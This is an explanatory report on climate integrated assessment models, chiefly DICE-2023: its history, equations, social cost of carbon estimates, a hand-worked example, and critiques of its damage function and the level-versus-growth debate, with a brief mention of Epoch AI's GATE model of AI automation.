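# Climate integrated assessment models, their critics, and what they teach about modeling AI

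## What integrated assessment models are and why they were built

An integrated assessment model (IAM) combines knowledge from several fields, which for climate change are mainly climate science and economics, in one consistent set of equations. Economic activity releases carbon dioxide, the gas warms the planet, and the harm from warming affects economic activity in turn, so a forecast of any one of these depends on the others. The best-known IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. Researchers use such models to compare climate policies and to estimate the harm, in dollars, from each ton of carbon dioxide.

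Economists disagree sharply about what that estimate is worth. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013) wrote in the abstract of *Climate Change Policy* that the models tell us "very little." At the time, the US government was relying on DICE and two similar models, PAGE and FUND. Its Interagency Working Group (IWG) had used them to set a common federal figure, with a central estimate of $21 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2010, raised to $33 in 2013 (both in 2007 dollars). Agencies used the figure to judge whether rules on vehicles, buildings and power plants were worth their cost. According to Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, the Environmental Protection Agency put the benefits of the regulations that used it at more than $1 trillion. Pindyck still did not want governments to wait for better models. He compared cutting emissions to buying insurance against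 a catastrophe, and he mentioned the case for a carbon tax that would start at the government's own figure.

People who model the economics of AI have reason to study this record because they too must combine a technical forecast with an economic one, with little data. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *GATE*, a model of how AI automation could change the economy, and called it an integrated assessment model.

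### From emissions to a dollar figure

Pindyck divided the usual analysis of climate policy into six elements. A modeler either computes each element within the model or assumes it.

1. Emissions. The modeler projects how much greenhouse gas the world will release, which takes a forecast of economic growth and another of emissions per dollar of output. There is one projection for unchanged policy and at least one more for a world that cuts its emissions.
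2. Concentrations. Oceans and plants absorb part of what people emit and the rest stays in the air. Equations for this carbon cycle turn a path of emissions into a path of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.
3. Temperature. More carbon dioxide means more warming, after a delay. The key number is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.
4. Economic impact. The damage function is the equation that turns a rise in temperature into a share of output lost. In principle it also covers harms without a market price, such as illness and social disruption, which the modeler converts into money. Pindyck considers this the most speculative element of the six.
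5. Abatement cost. Abatement means cutting emissions. Its future cost depends on technologies that do not exist yet, so the modeler has to guess at technical progress as well.
6. Social welfare. Abatement costs money now and prevents harm later, so the modeler needs a rule for comparing the two. Two parameters do most of the work. Pure time preference (δ) marks down welfare merely because it comes later, and the elasticity of marginal utility (η) sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer.

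δ, η and a forecast of economic growth determine the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the modeler marks down future dollars to compare them with dollars today. Small differences in the rate compound over the long periods that matter for climate. For example, $100 of damage a century from now counts for about $5 today at a rate of 3 percent, and about $37 at 1 percent.

Modelers measure the effect of any policy against a baseline, the projection if current policies continue. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) set the baseline for DICE-2023, the latest version of the model, by extending the climate policies of 2023 indefinitely. They treated those policies as equal to a worldwide carbon price of about $6 per ton, rising 2.5 percent a year, and the model then projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100. Other modelers use a different baseline,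 often a world with no climate policy, though emissions in such a world could still follow many different paths. *Scenarios* (2022), a history of the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes how researchers often used a single high-emission scenario from the panel's 1992 set of six as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the full range.

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present dollar value of all the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In effect, the modeler compares two runs that differ only by a little extra carbon dioxide in one year, follows the additional warming and lost consumption through every later year, discounts the losses and adds them up. Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2019 dollars, if the world stays on the baseline. If the world instead follows the policy the model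 identifies as best, the figure is $50, because a ton does less harm on a cooler path. Some papers price a ton of carbon instead of a ton of carbon dioxide, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. A price of $10 per ton of carbon dioxide equals about $37 per ton of carbon.

Putting the six elements in one model forces them to be consistent, whereas results taken from separate specialist studies and multiplied together might not be. The economic growth that drives emissions is the same growth that warming reduces, so a carbon tax that changes growth in one calculation also changes it in the other. This consistency helps when comparing policies, but it isn't evidence that the projections are right. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Growth, Technological Change, and Climate Change* (2018) concedes in its review of Nordhaus's work that consistent simulations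 can still be inaccurate forecasts.

### Two families of models

The name "integrated assessment model" covers two rather different kinds of tool. In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, Weyant (2017) calls them aggregate benefit-cost models and detailed process models, and dates the first of both kinds to about thirty years before the paper.

DICE, PAGE and FUND are benefit-cost models. They express both climate damage and the cost of abatement in money so that modelers can compare them. DICE treats the world as a single economy, while PAGE calculates losses region by region and FUND also splits them by sector, such as agriculture and forestry. Economists use these models to search for the path of emissions and carbon prices that would make the world best off overall, and to compute the social cost of carbon (SCC) for regulators (Weyant, 2014, *Integrated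 assessment of climate change*). The models can be very small. In 2017 the simplest version of DICE had 12 main equations and about 240 lines of code, and a run covering 1,000 years took five seconds.

Process models describe the physical means of cutting emissions in far more detail, and the largest have as many as half a million variables. IMAGE, MESSAGE, AIM and GCAM appear repeatedly in the IPCC's work. Many process models calculate the cheapest way to reach a target set by others, such as holding warming to 2 °C, rather than adding up climate damage into one figure.

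Climate scientists need estimates of future emissions to project the climate, and process models supply them. The IPCC produced its own emissions scenarios at first. In 2006 it handed the job to the research community, and the modelers set up a consortium to coordinate the work. The present system combines five storylines about population, growth and technology with seven levels of warming influence from greenhouse gases. Process models also have critics, who complain that the futures policymakers see depend on a few large, opaque models. The usual example is that many 2 °C scenarios rely heavily on growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon, a technology that did not exist at scale when modelers included it.

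The dispute over the SCC is different because it depends on putting a price on damage. From here on, this report therefore focuses mainly on the benefit-cost models.

### Where the models came from

Nordhaus came to climate modeling after a dispute about another kind of world model. In 1971 Jay Forrester of MIT published *World Dynamics*, a computer model of population, industry, pollution and natural resources. A year later a team that included Donella and Dennis Meadows used the same approach in *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome. It found that if trends continued, the world would reach the limits to growth within a century, and that the most likely result was a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity.

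Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". Its central charge was that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". He made the case more informally in an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974). Forrester's model had population growing faster as people became richer, while almost every study had found the opposite. Output per unit of input never rose in the model, although in the real economy it had been rising by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. The model also had no prices, so nobody in it economized when a resource ran short. Nordhaus thought the builders had no hope of understanding a model with more than forty variables, and he preferred models of one or two equations.

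Some of this criticism was unfair. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the *Limits* work, recounts in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) that Forrester published a rebuttal in 1974. Nordhaus had taken one equation for births, held every other variable fixed, and compared the result with historical data in which those variables were changing too. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates moved with income in roughly the way the data showed. That answers the complaint about population, but not the one about missing technical progress.

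How much the missing progress matters became clear when the *Limits* team published a sequel and Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduced the dispute to a few lines of algebra. Suppose that land is fixed, that population grows by 1 percent a year, and that the economy uses up half a percent of its remaining natural resources each year. Without technical progress, living standards fall forever. The drag on growth, however, is small:

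(0.2 × 1%) + (0.1 × 0.5%) = 0.25% a year

The first term is the effect of more workers sharing the same land, and the second is the effect of running down resources. If technology improves by more than a quarter of one percent a year, living standards rise forever instead. The historical rate in rich countries was 1 to 2 percent. Whether the model predicts collapse or endless growth therefore depends on one parameter, which *Limits* had in effect set to zero. Nordhaus concluded that the question is empirical, and that even the best economic model could hardly do more than frame it for people who study data. He did not claim to have proved the pessimists wrong, since nobody can guarantee that technology will keep improving.

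The first climate IAMs grew out of the energy models of the 1970s, which projected fuel demand and technology over several decades. In 1975 Nordhaus added a carbon cycle to one of these. It had seven reservoirs, and fixed fractions of the carbon passed between them each year. For instance, 11 percent of the carbon in the lower atmosphere went into the upper ocean, and 9 percent of the upper ocean's carbon came back. The model took economic growth as given and had no damage function, because nobody had yet added up the damage from warming. Nordhaus could only use it to find the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide below a chosen limit. Around 1990 he developed DICE, in which warming reduces economic output. He published an early version in 1992 and the complete model in a 1994 book. RICE, a version with separate regions, followed in 1996.

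DICE had to be simple because economists assume that people look ahead. What a household saves today depends on the incomes and interest rates it expects later, and those depend on what everyone saves, so the modeler has to solve for all periods at once. A climate scientist can compute the motion of air and seawater one step at a time, because it doesn't depend on expectations about the future. A full-scale climate model joined to a forward-looking economy would be far too large to solve. Nordhaus showed that a handful of nearly linear equations could stand in for the climate. The Academy regards this as a fundamental contribution in itself, though it adds that nature is not linear and that such shortcuts can mislead.

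Critics have since turned Nordhaus's 1973 charge against him. The economist Steve Keen did so in a 2021 article that Willer submitted to the Oregon legislature in *Testimony of Chuck Willer* (2023). Keen quotes Nordhaus asking whether anyone could take seriously a social scientist's predictions for the next 130 years, and argues that Nordhaus's own damage estimates amount to invented numbers. The point about long horizons is hard to dismiss, because estimates of the SCC look centuries ahead. The charge about data fits DICE less well, since the model includes technical progress and its equations draw on published research. But Nordhaus says that IAMs rest on calibration, which means setting each parameter from outside evidence instead of estimating the whole system statistically, and that the usual statistical tests do not apply to them. The quality of the calibration therefore depends on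 that evidence, and he calls the damage function the most difficult part to construct.

In 2018 Nordhaus shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with Paul Romer, who had brought technological innovation into the theory of long-run growth. The citation, which Vaitilingam (2018) quotes, honored Nordhaus "for integrating climate change into long-run macroeconomic analysis". Such an analysis needs estimates of climate damage, and the Academy cautioned that research on measuring that damage and its uncertainty was still in its infancy.

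## Linking emissions, climate and the economy in one model

DICE-2023 is a standard model of economic growth with a small climate model attached. In the growth model, society gives up some consumption today to build machines and factories, which let it consume more later. DICE adds a second kind of investment, emissions abatement, whose return is avoided climate damage. Barrage and Nordhaus published the equations in 2024, and their working draft of April 2023 prints most of the parameter values beside them. The model starts in 2020 and runs in five-year steps.

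### Welfare and output

The aim is to make total welfare, W, as large as possible over several centuries:

W = sum over all periods of L × [c^(1−η) / (1−η)] × Π

L is the world's population and c is consumption per person. The bracket converts consumption into utility, with η, the elasticity of marginal utility, as its only parameter. Π is the discount factor, the weight on welfare in each period, which is smaller for more distant periods. Consumption in principle covers health, leisure and the environment as well as things people buy.

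In earlier versions of DICE, Π depended only on pure time preference (δ). DICE-2023 adds two corrections for risk. One lowers the discount rate to account for uncertainty about economic growth. The other raises it because the model assumes that investment in abatement is about half as exposed to economic fluctuations as an ordinary investment. Adding half of a 5 percent risk premium to a riskless return of 2 percent gives a near-term rate of 4.5 percent, which then declines over time.

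Output, Q, comes from capital and labor:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of capital, A is productivity, and L is the whole population, which the model counts as labor. The exponents mean that 1 percent more capital raises output by about 0.3 percent, while 1 percent more labor raises it by about 0.7 percent. Climate damage takes a share Ω of output, and the cost of abatement takes a share Λ of what is left.

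The modelers fix the paths of L and A in advance. Population follows United Nations projections and levels off near 10.8 billion, and productivity grows at a slowing rate. Capital, on the other hand, depends on what people save. Each period society divides output between consumption (C) and investment (I), and investment goes into the next period's capital after some of the old capital has worn out:

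Q = C + I

next period's K = K × (1 − share worn out) + I

### From output to warming

Carbon dioxide emissions, E, depend on how much the world produces and how it produces it:

E = (σ × Y + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Y is output before any deduction for damage or abatement. Carbon intensity, σ, is the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output. The control rate, μ, is the share of emissions that climate policy prevents. In the draft, σ starts at 0.291 tons per $1,000 and at first falls by 1.5 percent a year even without new policy. At that starting value, output of $130 trillion releases about 38 billion tons a year. Land use adds 5.9 billion tons, and current policies prevent about 5 percent of the total, so roughly 42 billion tons enter the air.

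Methane and most other greenhouse gases now fall under the same control rate. Earlier versions assumed that policy could not reduce them, which made strict temperature targets harder to meet. With these gases and land use included, the emissions that policy can reduce equal 140 percent of industrial carbon dioxide emissions in 2020.

The next equations track how long the carbon dioxide stays in the air. The US National Academies' *Determining Temperature Changes in Response to CO2 Emissions* gives rough figures for a single ton. About 80 percent remains after 5 years, 60 percent after 20 years and 40 percent after a century. Some 20 percent is still there after a thousand years. DICE-2023 imitates this long decline with four reservoirs. Each receives a fixed fraction (ξ) of emissions and drains at its own speed, which a time constant (τ) sets:

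change in Rᵢ = ξᵢ × E − Rᵢ / (α × τᵢ)

The four amounts, R₁ to R₄, add up to the extra carbon in the atmosphere since 1765. They are just a convenient way to fit a curve. They don't correspond to real places such as the upper ocean, and one of them can even be negative.

The important new variable is α. Land and oceans absorb a smaller share of emissions as they fill up and the planet warms, so α rises and all four reservoirs drain more slowly. Older versions of DICE, like most other IAMs, left out this effect. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon remained in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons. Their new equations follow the historical record closely but match the full models poorly for the larger pulse.

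Carbon in the air then traps heat. Radiative forcing, F, measures the extra heat in watts per square meter:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₁₇₆₅) + forcing from other sources

M is the carbon in the atmosphere, and M₁₇₆₅ is the amount before industrialization. Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of M adds the same 3.93 watts, and each further ton traps a little less heat than the one before.

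Temperature responds in two parts, one fast and one slow. The fast part, which stands for the upper ocean, has a time lag of about 4 years and eventually adds 0.440 °C for each watt. The slow part stands for the deep ocean, with a lag of 236 years and an eventual 0.324 °C per watt. Together they give the model's climate sensitivity:

3.93 × (0.440 + 0.324) = 3.0 °C

If carbon dioxide doubled and then stayed constant, about 1.7 °C of warming would occur within a decade or two and another 1.3 °C over several centuries. Barrage and Nordhaus chose the model's parameters so that the total matches the IPCC's central estimate of 3 °C.

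### Damage, abatement and the choice between them

Warming, T, reduces output through the damage function:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Estimated damage is 0.8 percent of output at 1.5 °C of warming and 3.1 percent at 3 °C. The coefficient in the damage equation is based on published damage studies, an estimate for tipping points and an additional amount set by judgment. Because the equation squares the temperature, each extra tenth of a degree does more harm in a hotter world. The equation does not include the speed of warming, although slower warming would presumably give people more time to adapt.

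Damage links the climate back to the economy. A warmer world has less output to consume or invest, so capital grows more slowly, and a smaller economy emits less. This effect on emissions is weak because emissions depend on output before damage, and warming does not affect A or L, so past damage can reduce later production only through capital. If damage made the capital stock 4.4 percent smaller, output would fall by only another 1.3 percent, because capital has an exponent of 0.3. In DICE, climate change therefore reduces each year's output but does little to slow growth.

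Abatement also takes a slice:

Λ = θ₁ × μ^2.6

θ₁ is the cost of eliminating all emissions, as a share of output. It starts at 11 percent in 2020 and falls to 2.7 percent by 2100. The exponent of 2.6 makes the first cuts cheap and the last ones expensive. Halving emissions costs only about a sixth as much as eliminating them, since 0.5^2.6 is 0.16.

To set θ₁, the modelers use the price of a "backstop", meaning a technology or mix of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels. Barrage and Nordhaus put that price at $515 per ton in 2050, in 2019 dollars, which is the median from a set of detailed process models. They have it fall by 1 percent a year until 2050 and by 0.1 percent a year afterwards. They concede that the figure is high compared with some estimates for renewable energy or carbon capture. A little calculus then gives the cost of the last ton avoided at any control rate:

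cost of the last ton = backstop price × μ^1.6

For example, preventing 39 percent of emissions in 2050 means paying $515 × 0.39^1.6, or about $114, for the last ton. A worldwide carbon tax of $114 a ton would produce the same cut, because emitters would make every reduction that cost them less than the tax.

Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, points out that only two decisions remain in each period: how much to consume and how much to abate. The equations determine everything else. An algorithm adjusts both decisions in all periods together until it can find no change that raises W. It might try slightly more abatement in 2050, which reduces consumption that year and lowers the temperature in every later period. It keeps the change if the discounted gain from lower temperatures exceeds the loss from lower consumption. The method doesn't guarantee the best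 solution, but Barrage and Nordhaus say that in years of use they have seen no sign of a better one.

At the optimum, the last ton avoided costs as much as the harm it would have done. The best carbon tax therefore equals the social cost of carbon (SCC), unless a limit on the control rate prevents this. In the published results for 2050, the two are close: the tax is $115 and the SCC is $125. Barrage and Nordhaus let the control rate rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years and keep it from passing 100 percent until after 2120, when the world may remove slightly more carbon dioxide than it emits. To project a given policy instead of the best one, the modelers fix the path of the carbon price or the control rate.

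### The social cost of carbon as a ratio

W is an amount of utility, which has no natural unit. To express the harm from a ton in dollars, the modeler divides one effect on welfare by another:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C)

The top of the fraction is the change in W from one more ton of carbon dioxide in a given year, and the bottom is the change in W from one more dollar of consumption in the same year. The minus sign makes the SCC positive, since the ton lowers welfare and the dollar raises it. If a ton lowers W by 660 units and a dollar raises it by 10, the SCC is $66. Doubling the scale used to measure utility would double both changes and leave the SCC the same.

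When the algorithm solves the model, it also produces "shadow prices", which show how much W would change if one of the equations were loosened by one unit. Dividing the shadow price of emissions by that of consumption gives the SCC for each period. This ratio matches the figure from comparing two runs, but requires only one run.

The SCC is defined for any policy, good or bad, so it can be calculated for the baseline as well as the optimum. The SCC also depends on the year of emission. On the baseline, it rises from $66 for a ton emitted in 2020 to $175 for a ton emitted in 2050, because the world is hotter and richer by then and an extra ton does more damage.

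### One ton, worked by hand

A short calculation with round numbers illustrates roughly where such figures come from. It replaces most of DICE with a few constants.

The IPCC estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide warms the world by 0.45 °C, so a single ton warms it by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C. This division works because warming is nearly proportional to total emissions. The National Academies explain that this proportionality is something of a coincidence. As emissions accumulate, a larger share of each new ton stays in the air, but each ton in the air traps less heat, and the two effects roughly cancel.

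The warming also lasts. Carbon dioxide slowly leaves the air, which tends to cool the planet, while the oceans slowly catch up with the warming already under way, which tends to heat it, and these effects roughly cancel too. Modelers can therefore reasonably treat one ton as causing a small, permanent rise in temperature that comes fairly soon after the emission. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission*, found a median delay of 10.1 years between emission and peak warming, with a 90 percent range of 6.6 to 30.7 years.

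Now suppose the world is already 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialization and produces $130 trillion a year. The damage function is quadratic, so its slope at 1.5 °C is 2 × 0.003467 × 1.5, or about 0.0104. One more degree would cost 1.04 percent of output at that slope, which is $1.35 trillion a year. The harm from one ton is a tiny fraction of that:

$1.35 trillion × 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ = $0.61 a year

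If the harm grows by 2 percent a year along with the economy, and the discount rate (R) is 4.5 percent, the present value of all future harm is:

$0.61 / (0.045 − 0.02) = about $24

The IPCC's likely range for the warming, 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tons, would put the answer anywhere between $15 and $34.

DICE gives $66 on the baseline, mainly because warming continues past 1.5 °C. *DICE2023 (single region) Results*, in the documentation for an independent version of the program called DICEModel.jl, lists the official figures for baseline warming as 2.1 °C in 2050, 3.55 °C in 2100 and 4.9 °C in 2150. With a quadratic damage function, the harm from an extra ton is proportional to the warming that has already occurred, so in 2100 a ton costs 2.4 times as large a share of output as it would at 1.5 °C.

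It is easy to add this to the calculation. If warming rises from 1.5 °C by 0.028 °C a year, which is roughly the baseline's pace, the present value goes up by:

$0.61 × (0.028 / 1.5) / (0.045 − 0.02)² = about $18

The total is $42. The discount rate in DICE also declines over time, and a constant rate of 4 percent instead of 4.5 percent would raise the total to about $59.

The agreement with DICE is partly luck. The illustration starts a little too warm for 2020, leaves out the ten-year delay, and applies the damage function to any temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the function is not well suited to warming above 4 °C, which their baseline exceeds in the first half of the next century.

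### What DICE-2023 projects

Barrage and Nordhaus ran the model for several policies. The optimal policy is the one with the highest W, assuming every country takes part from 2025. In the Paris run, countries meet the pledges they had made by 2022 and then gradually tighten their policies. In the 2 °C run, the modelers cap warming at that level and the algorithm finds the best path within the limit.

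| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Emissions prevented in 2050 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain over baseline, present value | SCC for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.6 °C | 10% | 4.4% | none | $66 |
| Paris pledges, extended | 3.0 °C | 27% | 3.1% | $85 trillion | $61 |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 2.6 °C | 39% | 2.3% | $120 trillion | $50 |
| 2 °C limit | 2.0 °C | 55% | 1.4% | $107 trillion | $75 |

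All dollar figures are in 2019 dollars. The figures here replace those in the April 2023 draft, which had 3.8 °C of warming and a social cost of carbon of $61 on the baseline, and 2.7 °C and $53 at the optimum.

In the baseline scenario, annual carbon dioxide emissions grow from 43 billion tons in 2020 to 76 billion in 2100. In the optimal scenario, they fall to 16 billion, and damage in 2100 is about half as large. The gain of $120 trillion is slightly less than one year of world output, and just under 2 percent of the $6,540 trillion present value of all future consumption.

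Warming passes 2 °C in the optimal run because the damage function rises smoothly through that point, and emissions cuts beyond a certain level cost more than they save. The SCC is highest in the 2 °C run, even though that world is the coolest, because a strict limit works like a damage function that turns sharply upward at 2 °C, making an extra ton of emissions very costly.

But in these results, moving from the baseline to either 2.6 °C or 2 °C matters much more than which of the two is chosen. Holding warming to 2 °C gives up only $13 trillion of the $120 trillion gain. Near the optimum, the costs and benefits of a little more abatement nearly balance, so even a fairly large departure from the best policy loses little. The ranking of the two is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. Barrage and Nordhaus report that the 2 °C limit passes a cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2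 percent or if damage is about three times as high.

They also tried a limit of 1.5 °C and judged it infeasible. Emissions would have had to fall almost to zero within five years, which was possible in the model only if output fell by roughly 75 percent. The resulting SCC of $3,557 is of little use as a guide to policy.

### The case for a small model

Barrage and Nordhaus describe DICE as a highly simplified picture of reality, but argue that a model need not copy the world in detail to show how consumption today trades off against consumption a century from now. A small model is easier to understand, because a reader can trace a result back to the equation that produced it. DICE is also small enough for an algorithm to optimize. The 2023 draft reports that 11 scenarios covering 500 years took 12 seconds on a fast PC. Speed matters for studying uncertainty, which can take thousands of runs.

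Other people can also rebuild a small model and check it. The independent version, DICEModel.jl, reproduces the official emissions, temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations almost exactly, as well as the SCC for 2025 and 2050. It does not reproduce the 2020 SCC, giving $21 on the baseline instead of $66, and its documentation marks that result as still to be checked.

Simplifying a model can change its results, however. Cai reports that the ten-year steps in older versions of DICE made the best carbon tax up to about 50 percent higher than in a version with one-year steps. Cai also cites Folini and colleagues, who compared the climate equations of DICE-2016 with full-scale climate models and found the equations miscalibrated. DICE-2023 uses five-year steps and new climate equations, though Barrage and Nordhaus caution that few people have yet used or tested their version of the carbon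 cycle.

The model also treats everything people consume or invest as a single good. Barrage and Nordhaus mention this mainly as a problem for studying trade, but it affects damage estimates too. A lost harvest counts only as lost dollars, and any other output of equal value fully replaces it. The model also ignores taxes on energy and capital, which influence both fuel use and the returns investors expect.

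Technical progress in DICE follows a fixed schedule, so a high carbon tax does nothing to make clean energy cheaper. In the draft, Barrage and Nordhaus say the evidence is overwhelming that innovation responds to prices and regulations, but they left this response out because economists understand it poorly and because it makes the model harder to solve. If carbon prices do speed up innovation, DICE probably overstates the long-run cost of a strict policy.

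The assumption of perfect cooperation, by contrast, lowers the estimated cost of cutting emissions. Every country in the model applies the same carbon price to all its emissions, so the world always makes the cheapest cuts first. Barrage and Nordhaus call this highly optimistic, and the abatement equation can be used to estimate how much it matters. Suppose that only countries with half of the world's emissions and half of its output take part. To achieve the same global cut, they have to reduce their own emissions by twice the percentage, which costs 2^2.6, or about six times, as much per dollar of their output. Because they produce half of the world's output, the total cost is about three times as high. If the global target is above 50 percent, they cannot reach it without removing carbon dioxide from the air.

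## Choosing the damage function

The damage equation in DICE-2023 multiplies the square of the warming by a single number, 0.003467. Doubling that number would roughly double the SCC, the estimated harm from each ton of carbon dioxide. Economists disagree about how to estimate the number, whether damage really grows with the square of temperature, and whether warming lowers output once or permanently slows growth.

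### How Barrage and Nordhaus reached 3.1 percent

Barrage and Nordhaus set the whole damage curve by estimating damage at a single temperature, 3 °C. They began with a survey of published studies, which implied a loss of 1.62 percent of output, compared with 1.22 percent from a similar survey for DICE-2016. The surveyed studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme weather and social unrest.

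To this they added 1 percent for tipping points, which are parts of the climate system that could change abruptly or irreversibly as the planet warms. That figure comes from one study, which Simon Dietz and colleagues published in 2021. The last addition, 0.5 percent, is a judgment. It stands for missing sectors, for harms that nobody has reliably measured, for uncertainty in general and for research too recent to be in the survey. The coefficient follows from the total:

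1.62% + 1% + 0.5% = 3.12%

0.0312 / 3² = 0.003467

Almost half of the total therefore comes from one paper and a judgment. The new coefficient is nearly twice the one in DICE-2016.

Bob Ward of the London School of Economics, a critic interviewed in Ursin's *DICE* (2024), complained that modelers treat anything too complicated or unknown as zero, and gave tipping points as an example. DICE-2023 does include tipping points, but its allowance of 1 percent of output is modest if they could lead to mass displacement and war, as Ward fears.

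The equation also assumes that damage is proportional to output, so a world twice as rich loses twice as many dollars at the same temperature. It uses only the current temperature, but sea level also depends on how long the planet has been warm, which the equation captures only indirectly.

Barrage and Nordhaus warn about temperatures above 4 °C because they fitted the equation to estimates for 1 to 4 °C of warming, and evidence beyond that is very limited. They considered this range adequate because their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. But an SCC calculation runs longer than that and requires a damage estimate for every year. The equation gives a loss of 7.0 percent of output at 4.5 °C and 12.5 percent at 6 °C.

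### The charge that damage functions are made up

Pindyck wrote in 2013 that the damage functions in most IAMs are "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". He meant that no economic theory exists from which modelers could derive the shape of the curve, not that they had ignored one. People can at least argue about which probability distribution for climate sensitivity best fits the scientific results, but he thought economists knew almost nothing about damages.

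He found the more detailed models no better in this respect. Richard Tol, who developed FUND, introduced equations for its sectors with the words "The assumed model is" and in one place called the model ad hoc.

Pindyck also wrote that modelers usually choose parameters that give almost no loss at 1 °C, a loss of 1 or 2 percent at 2 °C, and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4 °C, because those figures match common opinion. Sometimes they cite the IPCC in support, as Nordhaus did in 2008 when he quoted the panel's 2007 report that 4 °C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of GDP. But the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several IAMs, so modelers who cited it were checking their models against other models.

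DICE-2023 partly addresses this. A reader can trace the 1.62 percent to a list of studies and see what they omit, and Barrage and Nordhaus say which part of the total is judgment. But the list overlaps closely with the global studies in the IPCC's latest report, so it avoids circularity only to the extent that those studies rest on new observations.

Pindyck's complaint about the shape of the curve is harder to answer. Suppose three modelers all accept a loss of 3.12 percent at 3 °C. One has damage rise with the square of temperature, as in DICE, another with the cube, and another with the fourth power. Simple arithmetic gives the following losses of output:

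| Warming | Square (DICE-2023) | Cube | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4.5 °C | 7.0% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

At 1.5 °C the three curves differ by at most 0.6 percent of output. That is a few months of ordinary economic growth, too small a difference to detect reliably in world economic statistics. At 6 °C their estimated losses range from an eighth of output to half. Pindyck called it "completely meaningless" to put 5 °C or 7 °C into such formulas.

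Not every alternative formula makes this much difference. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman suggested one in 2009 that allows for greater losses at high temperatures than the version of DICE then in use. In Weitzman's formula, the share of output that survives is:

exp(−β × T²)

Fitted to the same 3.12 percent loss at 3 °C, this formula gives a loss of 11.9 percent at 6 °C. The older DICE formula, without its linear term, gives 11.4 percent. Both results are slightly below that of the plain square because both formulas keep losses from exceeding 100 percent. The power of T affects the loss far more than the choice among these three formulas.

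Modelers also disagree about how much damage 3 °C of warming would do. Barrage and Nordhaus tried an alternative damage function based on work by the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, whose preferred estimates center on a loss of about 9 percent of output at that temperature, nearly three times the DICE figure. With this function, the SCC for 2020 is $124 a ton, compared with $50 at the standard optimum and $66 on the standard baseline. The SCC rises by less than the damage coefficient does, presumably because heavier damage leads to deeper emissions cuts and therefore less warming.

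### A lower level or slower growth

Suppose that a hot year reduces a country's output by 1 percent. If this is a "level effect", output returns to its old path as soon as the weather cools. If the next 50 years are all equally hot, the economy ends up 1 percent smaller than it would have been. If it is a "growth effect", the country never makes up the lost ground, and each hot year takes away another 1 percent:

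1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = about 40%

So the same measured loss in a single year can mean a mild problem or an enormous one.

DICE is close to a pure level-effect model because past damage does little to slow growth in it. Dimitri Zenghelis of the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, the other critic Ursin interviewed, says DICE wipes the slate clean after each year. That slightly overstates it, since some damage carries over through the capital stock, but the complaint is fair because damage that destroys assets should weaken the economy's capacity to grow.

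Pindyck also expected warming to affect growth. Some harm is permanent, such as deaths and destroyed ecosystems. Spending on sea walls and air conditioning also leaves firms and governments less money for research and new machinery. One objection is that if each extra degree slowed growth forever, the incomes of two countries that differed only in temperature would drift apart without limit.

In principle, data can help decide between the two. With a level effect, growth is unusually low in a hot year, then unusually high as output returns to its path, while a growth effect produces no such rebound. Researchers therefore include the temperatures of earlier years, called "lags", in their equations and add up the effects over time. The results depend heavily on how many lags they include.

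### What the statistical studies found

Most of this research uses panel data, which are records of many places over many years. Researchers look at whether a country's economy grows more slowly in its unusually warm years. They compare each country with itself because countries such as Norway and Nigeria differ in much more than temperature.

Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken published an influential study of this kind in 2012. They used 50 years of temperature and rainfall data from 136 countries. According to Pindyck's summary, they found that higher temperatures reduce the growth rate of GDP but not its level. Ravi Bansal and Marcelo Ochoa also found that higher temperatures reduce growth, using data for 147 countries from 1950 to 2007.

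In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published a country-level study in *Nature* in which the effect of temperature is non-linear. The harm from one more degree then depends on how warm a country already is, so no single figure for the effect of 1 °C applies to every country.

In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures*, Pretis, Schwarz, Tang and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of curve and searched a country panel for observations that did not fit. They found 81 outlying country-years, where chance alone would have produced about 7. Most were in central Africa and eastern Asia, with a peak in the early 1990s. Pretis and colleagues suggested measurement errors or the collapse of the Soviet Union as possible causes.

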